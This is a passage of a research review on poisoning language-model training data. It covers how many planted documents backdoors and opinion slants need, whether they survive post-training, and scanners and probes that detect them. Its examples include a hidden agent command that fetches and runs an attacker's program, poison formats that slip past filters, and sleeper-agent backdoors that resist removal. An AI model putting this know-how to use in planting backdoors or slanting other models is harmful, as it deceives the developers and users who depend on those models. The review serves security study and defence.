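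A simple argument predicts that *a* should be exactly 2. Picture the model's error on clean text as the height of a bowl, with the clean model at the bottom. Poison pulls the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom the bowl is almost flat, and the height grows with the square of the distance. In one dimension, if the poison pulls with force *g* and the bowl has curvature *h*, the model moves by ε*g*/*h* and its error rises by

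½ × *h* × (ε*g*/*h*)² = ε² × *g*²/(2*h*).

Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the error changes smoothly around a well-defined minimum, only whole powers of ε can appear, and the leading term is normally ε². Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so real training must violate at least one of those assumptions.

They suggest that the bowl is extremely flat in some directions, where a model learns so slowly that training ends before it has finished. More training lets the model learn more from clean text in those directions, but also lets the poison push it further. If the unlearned part shrinks with training time *T* as *T* to the power −β, and the influence of the poison grows as *T* to the power γ, then at the point where the two effects balance

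*a* = 2β/(β + γ).

This β is unrelated to the β in the formulas for attack success. If β is three times γ, for example, *a* is 1.5. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support the claim about very flat directions, but Halder and colleagues treat the link to language-model training as a hypothesis.

The exponent *a* also changes during training. In the theory, it starts near 1 and rises for larger models but falls towards 0 for smaller ones, so the damage to smaller models depends less and less on the share. In the experiments, both *C* and *a* were higher for larger models at the end of training. A higher *C* means more damage at a given share, but a higher *a* makes the damage fall faster as the share shrinks, so the fits don't show that larger models are more fragile at every poisoning rate.

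These experiments also don't fully separate share from count. Each curve compares models that have trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher share also means more poison. The curve's level and exponent both changed during training, which wouldn't happen if the share alone mattered. The change in exponent also rules out damage following a fixed power of the count. The case for the share rests mainly on the theory, in which poison and clean text pull on the same parameters in proportion to their amounts. Halder and colleagues also warn that the law may fail at very small shares.

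### Count or share depends on the aim

The number of poisoned documents therefore matters more than their share of the corpus when an outsider plants a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the share matters more when the aim is to lower a model's overall quality. Shifting a model's opinion on a familiar subject probably falls in between, because the corpus already contains text that takes the other side.

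Even for backdoors, the number depends on the behaviour. The hidden tool call in *SilentCall* took at least 750 fine-tuning examples, while GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 to learn the switch to German. The gap is larger in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on a backdoor for agents in a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. With either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on at most 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, ten times the larger amount, the figure after post-training was 20%.

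The documents in that experiment were about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain only slightly more text than the 250 planted by Souly and colleagues. The attack still failed with 50,000 documents, which contain about 24 times as much text as those 250. The corpus size was fixed and each result comes from a single run, so this comparison can't show whether count or share was responsible. But it does show that a number of documents sufficient to produce gibberish can be far too small to produce a more complicated behaviour.

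### From 13 billion parameters to the largest models

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, differ from the models in these experiments in more than size, so the same poison counts may not apply to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise does not assume that a success rate from one experiment holds in another setting.

One difference is the amount of training per parameter. The Pythia experiments offer a partial test, because the model at the latest starting point had already been trained on about 298 billion tokens, a little over 40 per parameter, and still learned the backdoor in about four poisoned batches. Zhang and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 167 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But at their poisoning rate of 0.1%, its training data included 100 million poisoned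 tokens, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of a few hundred documents.

More training also puts more clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 documents spread evenly, the gap was about 48 million tokens for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and about 1 billion for their largest. In Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, it would be 22 billion. The backdoor survived the first twentyfold increase, and Olmo 3 would add another of about the same size. After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues describe at most 3,000 steps of clean training, which is only about 6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly over those steps, which suggests that it might survive longer gaps, but a half-learned association could fade faster than one the model had already fully learned.

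Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If the router always sent the trigger to the same experts, the poisoned documents would keep training the same parameters and might work as well as in a dense model. If it spread the trigger across different experts, each would be trained on fewer poisoned documents. Both possibilities are conjecture, and Souly and colleagues pretrained only dense models, so their results don't favour either one.

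Developers increasingly end pretraining with a phase of selected text, which could help or hurt an attacker. Poisoned documents that pass the selection arrive late, so their effect has little time to fade. The results from Pythia's latest starting point show that a nearly finished model can still learn a backdoor at the low learning rate used near the end of training. If the selection keeps the poison out, a backdoor learned earlier must survive the whole phase, which in Olmo 3 lasted 100 billion tokens, about sixteen times the length of the clean training in the Pythia experiments. Those experiments also continued on the same general mixture of text, so they didn't test whether selected text removes a backdoor faster.

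Repetition makes the count ambiguous. Ettinger and colleagues repeated some web text up to seven times, and 36 documents repeated seven times would produce 252 exposures. Souly and colleagues counted distinct texts, so their pretraining results leave open whether those exposures would work as well as 250 different documents. Fine-tuning results hint that repeats do add up. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the largest changes in the bigger models came only after three to six passes through the same data. The paper therefore suggests stopping training early as a possible defence.

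Deduplication, by contrast, could reduce 250 copies of one page to a single document. The gibberish documents would probably survive a filter that removes only exact copies, because each began with a different excerpt and continued with different random tokens. Souly and colleagues did not test this. The Pythia model they used had been pretrained on deduplicated text, but they added their poison afterwards, so it never went through a filter.

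## Whether planted behaviour survives later training and checks

Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document backdoor only on base models, which few people use directly. Most people use assistants that developers make from these models, so the public would encounter the backdoor only if it still worked after post-training and nobody found it first.

Post-training could disable a backdoor in two ways. It can train directly against the planted behaviour, for instance by making nonsensical answers less probable. It also changes the form of the input. A base model continues a page of text, but an assistant receives each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Fine-tuning trains the model on many sensible replies after those markers, so a link it learned from web pages between a trigger string and gibberish might not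 carry over to chat.

Post-training data almost never contains the trigger, so it can't directly teach the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison that enters during pretraining also lasts.

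### Four behaviours after post-training

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. This was about 5% of the full training run for the open models whose design they copied. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The team then fine-tuned each model on public conversations and safety examples, and finished with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The poisoned documents were dialogues, but none used the finished assistants' chat template.

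The gibberish backdoor survived best. After all post-training, some models answered with gibberish every time the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, their answers were indistinguishable from those of unpoisoned models.

A second backdoor that also lasted made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions or documents. In the larger models it extracted more text than a handwritten request for the same purpose, but in the smallest model it extracted less.

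The third planted behaviour was a preference with no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. When tested on wordings that the poison had not used, the finished assistants still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned assistants did.

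The remaining backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety. The models had never learned the behaviour reliably, so post-training does not explain this result. When the trigger appeared, they often wrote broken text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. After its shortened training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. A stronger model might learn the backdoor from the same poisoned data.

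At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They don't claim success at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents total about 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts, so these results don't show whether Souly and colleagues' backdoor would have survived.

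### A hidden command in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more harmful behaviour with longer post-training. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using the design of the open Qwen3 models. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands, first with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

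The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that could come up in a user's own request. The table gives the results for the file-path trigger after all post-training, with poison at 0.1% of the corpus. The percentages in the second and fourth columns are averages over three training runs.

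| Parameters | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three runs | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% | 50.9% |

The rare trigger worked much less well, with at least one hit on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts from the smallest model to the largest. With either trigger, the backdoor grew stronger with model size. The amount of data was the same for all three sizes, so the quantity of poison can't explain this. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern only for the backdoor that repeats prompts.

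Post-training also made this backdoor more visible. Before post-training, the largest model produced the command at least once on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it. The base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test seldom revealed what the model had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed a backdoor that worked in the finished agent.

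Ordinary tests would not have revealed the planted behaviour. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Without the trigger, the finished agents wrote the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### What 32 tries do to the figure

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look much stronger. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

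1 − (1 − *p*)³².

A backdoor that works 2% of the time would then succeed at least once on 48% of prompts, and one that works 10% of the time would succeed at least once on 97% of them.

The measured figures are lower than this formula predicts. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare trigger worked on 1.8% of single tries, which should give about 44% over 32 tries, but the result was 10.5%. The backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some prompts and never on many others, where more tries don't help.

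Hu and colleagues use 32 tries because an agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one command to run. That is reasonable for breaking into a computer but would be misleading for propaganda, because a chatbot that took a government's side in one answer out of 32 would persuade very few people. The single-try figure of 50.9% is also better for comparison with attack success rates from experiments that count each answer separately.

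### How many documents last

The 0.1% rate is roughly half a million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. They also tried fewer documents, with one training run for each combination. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries after all post-training. A dash means they report no such run.

| Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
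|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Ordinary | 0.0% | – | – |

With 250 documents, none of the five models produced the command in about 32,000 attempts. With 2,500, the 1.4% for the largest model amounts to roughly 22 hits in 32,000 attempts. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behaviour, did no comparable post-training, and used documents about eight times as long.

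The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents don't fit the idea that a fixed number has the same effect at every model size. That number gave 20.8% in the middle model and 0.8% in the largest, whose corpus was two and a half times the size. The smallest model had the highest share of poison but reached only 0.6%, so share alone doesn't explain the results, though it might explain the drop from the middle model to the largest. Chance could also account for much of that drop, since three runs of the largest model with the rare trigger at the 0.1% rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

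The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. Hu and colleagues compared two poison designs at the same 0.1% rate. With the ordinary trigger, one design gave 92.7% in the largest model and the other gave 3.2%. An estimate of how many documents an attacker needs is therefore of little use without a description of their content.

Commercial post-training is probably also more extensive than in these experiments. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 144,000 examples and used 9,369 preference pairs. *Alignment Pretraining* uses roughly 15 times as many of each. More clean training might weaken a backdoor further, or it might make little difference if none of the examples relates to the planted behaviour.

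DPO, for example, had different effects in two experiments. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data worked more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean data, a separate model rated answers similarly whether or not the trigger was present, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect. In the terminal agents, DPO left the backdoor almost unchanged, possibly because the preference pairs dealt with harmful requests rather than terminal commands.

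The figure of 250 documents applies to base models, and the number needed to affect a finished assistant is unsettled. For gibberish, Zhang and colleagues' results put the threshold between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. For the hidden command, even 50,000 documents had only a weak and erratic effect. To measure survival at full scale, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and test which ones remain at the end.

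### Finding a few hundred texts in a corpus

A developer could also try to remove the poisoned documents before training. The largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain 260 million documents, only about one in a million of them poisoned. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would flag 2.6 million of them along with the poisoned ones, too many for people to read.

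The developer could discard everything flagged, since losing 1% of the corpus would do little harm. The risk then depends on how many poisoned documents the detector misses. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the detector catches 90%, 250 remain. The detector would have to catch more than 96% to leave fewer than 100, the number that failed in the pretraining experiment. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison.

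How likely a filter is to catch poisoned documents depends on what they contain. Zhang and colleagues expect a perplexity filter could catch random characters and a toxicity filter might catch some of the dialogues about harmful requests. They think their product comparisons and false facts would pass most filters, because they are written in plain English and have none of the usual signs of a bad web page.

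If the trigger is rare, the developer can also search for odd strings that recur on unrelated pages. This search would produce many false alarms, because real corpora are full of such strings, including product codes and fragments of page layout. It would not expose an ordinary trigger. But anyone who learned the trigger could find the poisoned documents with a simple text search, and some recent methods try to recover the trigger from the finished model.

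### Recovering a trigger from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones.

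The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it generate text with 510 settings. Some of this text closely resembles the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects short strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary questions.

The scanner uses three measurements to rate how suspicious a string is. The first is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The other two measure how predictable the output becomes and how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner then tests the ten most suspicious strings on another set of questions to see whether any substantially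 changes the answers.

The team tested it on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Souly and colleagues found that clean training after poisoning had a similar effect, so the scanner might have more trouble finding a backdoor planted early in pretraining.

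The team poisoned 45 of the 47 models itself by fine-tuning them until they stopped improving, and downloaded the other two, already backdoored, from Hugging Face. None of the experiments covers a model poisoned by an outsider's 250 web pages scattered among millions of others. The model might train on each page only once, and it could learn the association without memorising any page well enough to reproduce it. The scanner would then have no strings to test.

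Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

### Other ways to inspect a model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method that does not need memorised text. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so on new prompts the gap between the two models should be largest where the suspect does something unusual.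 Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also produce a larger gap, so an investigator can identify the general subject without finding the exact trigger.

One of their test backdoors made the model argue for redistributing wealth only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the gap and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first. The ranking for this backdoor scored about 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a backdoor about Harry Potter scored up to 0.78, compared with 0.18. The researchers had chosen some of the prompts for their closeness to the triggers, so an investigator with a less suitable set might find less.

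The assumption that the second model is clean is also doubtful when the poison comes from the open web, because two developers who train on copies of the same pages could take in the same planted text. If both models had learned the backdoor, comparing them might not reveal it.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can detect an active backdoor. According to the review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on deliberately backdoored models ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, without being given the trigger. The review warns that this may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Because a probe detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for vetting one before release.

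*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and they could suppress the switch by removing certain features. However, they knew the trigger from the start, and a developer facing real poisoning would not.

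Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted action to what triggers it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

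### When there is no trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one with two patterns of behaviour. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a trigger *T*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*₁(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*₀(*y* | *x*) if it does not.

Their scanner looks for a string that moves the model from *p*₀ to *p*₁, so it can miss belief manipulation, which changes *p*₀ itself. If planted text has taught a model to favour HP over Epson, the scanner could add thousands of strings to a question about printers without finding one that accounts for the preference. Even if the model reproduced a poisoned dialogue word for word, the text would look like any other product recommendation.

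Checks on an agent's actions would not help against slanted text either. Hu and colleagues recommend inspecting an agent's commands before they run, which could stop a harmful command whatever the trigger was, but a slanted account of a border dispute involves no command to block.

To find belief manipulation, a developer has to ask the model about the right subject and judge the answers. An answer about the height of Mont Blanc is easy to check in an atlas, but a disputed border has no agreed answer to check against. Zhang and colleagues could measure the planted preferences because they had trained unpoisoned models on the same corpus for comparison. A developer who doesn't know which documents are poisoned can't train an unpoisoned model this way.

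Comparing a model with one from another developer is more practical. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method on political censorship in two Chinese models, where the behaviour depends on a subject rather than a secret string. For one of them, Qwen2.5, the ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.54, depending on how they measured the gap, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Such a comparison can point to subjects that a model treats unusually, but it can't show whether the cause was planted text, ordinary web content or the developer's own choices in post-training.

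## From hidden triggers to political opinions

Unlike a backdoor, an opinion has to appear in answers to ordinary questions. The model has also usually been trained on a lot of text about the subject, including text that takes the other side. Both differences should make it harder to teach a model an opinion than to make it output gibberish after a rare string. In the closest pretraining test, Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another.

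### Competing with what the model has read

Suppose that a model takes each side of a dispute as often as its training documents do. This is a crude assumption, but it gives a sense of what an outsider has to overcome. If the corpus contains *N* documents about the dispute, evenly divided, and the outsider adds *P* documents for one side, the share of answers taking that side is

*s* = (*N*/2 + *P*) / (*N* + *P*).

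Solving for the number of planted documents gives

*P* = *N* × (*s* − ½) / (1 − *s*).

To raise the share from 50% to 60%, the outsider needs to add a quarter as many documents as the corpus already contains on the subject. To raise it from 50% to 75%, the outsider needs to add as many as it already contains. If the corpus contains 400 documents about an obscure fishing dispute, 100 planted ones would raise the share to 60%. If it contains four million about abortion, the same change would take a million.

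Under this assumption, only text on the same subject dilutes the planted documents. But a larger crawl usually brings in more of that text, so the number of planted documents has to grow with the corpus unless hardly anyone else writes about the subject.

Real training is more complicated, because a model learns more from some documents than from others and draws on what it has read about related subjects. The formula still gives two testable predictions. Obscure subjects should be easier to slant than familiar ones, and the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant only where the corpus contains little that contradicts them.

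*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) also measured poison as a share of text on the same topic, but in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents in a store before it answers. For each of 42 debate topics, the researchers added two, four, five or seven documents that supported only one side. Even at seven per topic, the 294 added documents made up less than 0.6% of a store of about 52,000. However, the researchers calculated the poisoned share for each topic from the documents on that topic alone, which gives a much higher figure.

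Such small numbers don't apply to training. A retrieval system can put several planted documents in the model's context just before it answers, while seven pages in a pretraining corpus each change the parameters slightly, perhaps months before anyone asks the question.

Language may matter in a similar way. Graf and colleagues expect that an outsider could more easily saturate the available text in a language with little writing online, which would put people who train models in that language at greater risk. They did not test this.

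### One company over another

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 40 tokens of Olmo 3's web text per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The poisoned documents favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and the team trained separate models for each pair.

For every pair, the team wrote 60 short texts by hand, each a question and an answer, giving different reasons for the preference, such as safety, comfort or cost. In one, someone asks which planes pilots prefer to fly, and the answer is Boeing because flight crews praise its cockpits. The team used 40 of these texts as poison and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

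Like Zhang and colleagues, the team tested the models by comparing two answers with the names swapped. The unpoisoned base models scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% that a model with no preference would score.

Poisoning raised the base models' scores by 3 to 21 points. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, scores for all five model sizes rose by about 19 to 21 points, to between 71% and 74%. At 0.001%, the smallest model's score rose by 3.0 points and the largest model's by 11.2.

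Graf and colleagues organise these results by poisoning rate and describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher rates. But the largest model trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, so at the same rate it trained on twenty times as much poisoned text. The results look more orderly when sorted by the amount of poisoned text.

### The same results by count

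The paper reports poisoning rates, from which a simple calculation gives the counts:

poisoned tokens = parameters × 40 × poisoning rate.

The table applies this formula to all fifteen combinations of size and rate. The second column gives a rough number of texts. It assumes 50 tokens per text because the comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged 37.5 words. The last two columns give the rise in score, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

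| Poisoned tokens | Short texts | Parameters | Poisoning rate | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 520 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 2,100 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 5,200 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 5,700 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
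| 520,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 12,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 21,000 | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 52,000 | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 57,000 | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 104,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 120,000 | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
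| 10.4 million | 208,000 | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 567,000 | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.04 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, similar amounts of poisoned text produced similar shifts, even when the poisoning rate differed tenfold. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. At ten times those amounts, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The larger model had trained on eleven times as much clean text, but this seems to have made little difference.

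One comparison fits less well, because the largest model moved by 11.2 points after 520,000 poisoned tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 after 600,000. The extra 80,000 tokens are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Clean text may have somewhat weakened the effect of the poisoned text in the largest model, or the gap may be chance, since each score comes from only 20 test comparisons for each of three company pairs.

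The shift also grew gradually, by roughly 7 or 8 points for each tenfold increase between 26,000 and about a million tokens. Souly and colleagues found something closer to a threshold for backdoors, with none succeeding from 100 documents and a strong one from 250. The number of texts needed to shift a preference depends on how large a shift the poisoner wants.

Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or about 8,400 comments' worth of text. Based on Graf and colleagues' results, that much slanted text would probably move a base model from favouring the promoted company in roughly 53% of comparisons to favouring it in between 64% and 69%. The amount of text that reliably made a model write gibberish would therefore still leave it favouring the rival company in about a third of comparisons.

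Above roughly 2.6 million tokens, extra poison had almost no effect. The team had only 40 texts for each pair, so it used each one about 13 times to reach 26,000 tokens and about 26,000 times to reach 52 million. After thousands of copies, another copy probably taught the model nothing new. More varied texts might have raised the ceiling and also worked better at the lower token counts.

The count may have mattered more than the rate because of the choice of subject. People write a lot about Boeing and Airbus, but they seldom write that one is better than the other for cargo airlines, so the clean text may have contained little to compete with the poison. If the formula for a contested subject applied here, eleven times as much clean text should have contained about eleven times as much competing text, and the same poison should have moved the larger model much less than the smaller one,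 but it didn't. The nearly neutral scores of the unpoisoned models are consistent with a lack of competing text, though they could also reflect a balance of strong views on both sides.

A dispute such as the war in Ukraine is different because many web pages argue directly for one side or the other, and a larger corpus would contain more of them. Graf and colleagues' results therefore support a near-constant number of poisoned documents for a narrow comparison that few others write about, in models far smaller than commercial ones, but they don't establish that the number stays near-constant for political opinions.

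### Fading after fine-tuning

The team then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples from the Olmo 3 project. This removed most of the planted preference, especially in the larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. Across the three rates, the largest model ended 2.3 to 3.3 points above its unpoisoned equivalent.

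After fine-tuning, the amount of poison no longer predicted the size of the shift. The smallest model, trained on about 5,200 poisoned texts, was still 5.5 points above its clean equivalent, while the largest, trained on about a million, was only 2.6 points above. At all three rates, the remaining shift in the two largest models was at most 3.3 points.

The format of the poison also affected how much of the shift remained after fine-tuning. The results in the table come from texts laid out like a chat log, with labels for the user and the assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. The team also tried a version labelled only "Q" and "A" and another with no labels. At a rate of 0.1%, both shifted base models about as much as the chat logs did. After fine-tuning, the version without labels left the two largest models 0.1 points above and 0.3 points below their clean equivalents, which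 is effectively no shift. The question-and-answer version left them 2.8 and 2.2 points above.

Text without labels worked about as well as the other formats in the base models but left no measurable preference in the larger fine-tuned ones. This is inconvenient for an outsider, because unlabeled text looks most like an ordinary comment and so is the hardest to filter out.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, larger models kept more of a planted terminal command through post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the preference, even though they had trained on more poison.

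The variety of the text might account for part of this. Hu and colleagues' more successful poison covered 20 technical domains, with 500 topics in each and 50 styles of document, and every document stated in ordinary prose that a certain file path called for the command. They suggest that the model learns such prose as knowledge, but learns imitation dialogues as a pattern of response that later chat training can easily replace. Graf and colleagues' 40 repeated texts are more like the dialogues. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, even the less successful dialogue poison had more effect on larger models, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

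The content of the later training could also matter. Clean post-training data has little to do with the attacker's command, but chat data contains many requests for advice and careful answers that weigh several options. A larger model might learn this way of answering more thoroughly and apply it to Citroën and Renault as well. This is conjecture, but it fits the earlier evidence that text contradicting a planted behaviour weakens it much faster than unrelated text.

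Some of the contrast may come from how the two teams tested their models. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, then tested the fine-tuned model in a new chat format. The drop in score therefore reflects both the fine-tuning and the change in format. Hu and colleagues used the final chat format at every stage.

The two teams also set the amount of training text differently. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for their smallest model and 25 for their largest. Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter at every size, so their larger models were trained on more text in total. Neither team therefore varied size alone.

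Zhang and colleagues' results don't follow either pattern. Their planted preferences survived post-training with no clear relation to model size, so larger models don't always lose a planted preference. Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, or about a million each if divided evenly. Graf and colleagues used 28 million tokens on a single comparison in their 709-million-parameter model, and less than one point of the effect survived.

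Running varied prose about two companies through Hu and colleagues' pipeline would help separate these explanations. They say it remains an open question whether planted behaviour that is more than a memorised string would last as well as their command did, and a political opinion is behaviour of that kind.

### Slanting a name or a group in fine-tuning

Researchers planted slants in fine-tuning data before anyone tried it in pretraining, and the fine-tuning experiments give the lowest counts of poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried to make models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned the models for ten passes over about 5,000 examples from ten datasets of judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a review was favourable or a comment was toxic.

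In the most effective version, the poisoned examples were hostile sentences about James Bond labeled "positive". With 100 of them, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, on 13 tasks that were not in the training data.

Wan and colleagues also tried correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would have no reason to reject. They picked favourable sentences that mentioned James Bond often but that another model had rated as negative. Many of these were only mildly favourable. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, so 400 correctly labelled examples had less effect than 100 mislabelled ones. An outsider who sticks to accurate but one-sided statements, which fact-checking would not remove, might likewise need more documents than one who uses false statements.

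The team used the same method to make the model treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as positive, although the model must already have learned it as an insult. This is good evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can override an existing association. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, where the poison would compete with ordinary uses of the same words throughout the run.

The task was also simpler than expressing an opinion. The models labeled sentences that someone else had written, and the name worked much like a trigger. A model that marks every review of a politician's speech as positive wouldn't necessarily praise that politician when asked about tax policy.

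Bowen and colleagues' experiment on hostility to Joe Biden came closer, because the models wrote their own replies. The team also used up to 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. Neither team added clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so their results can't show whether the slant depended on the number of poisoned examples (100) or their share of the data (2%).

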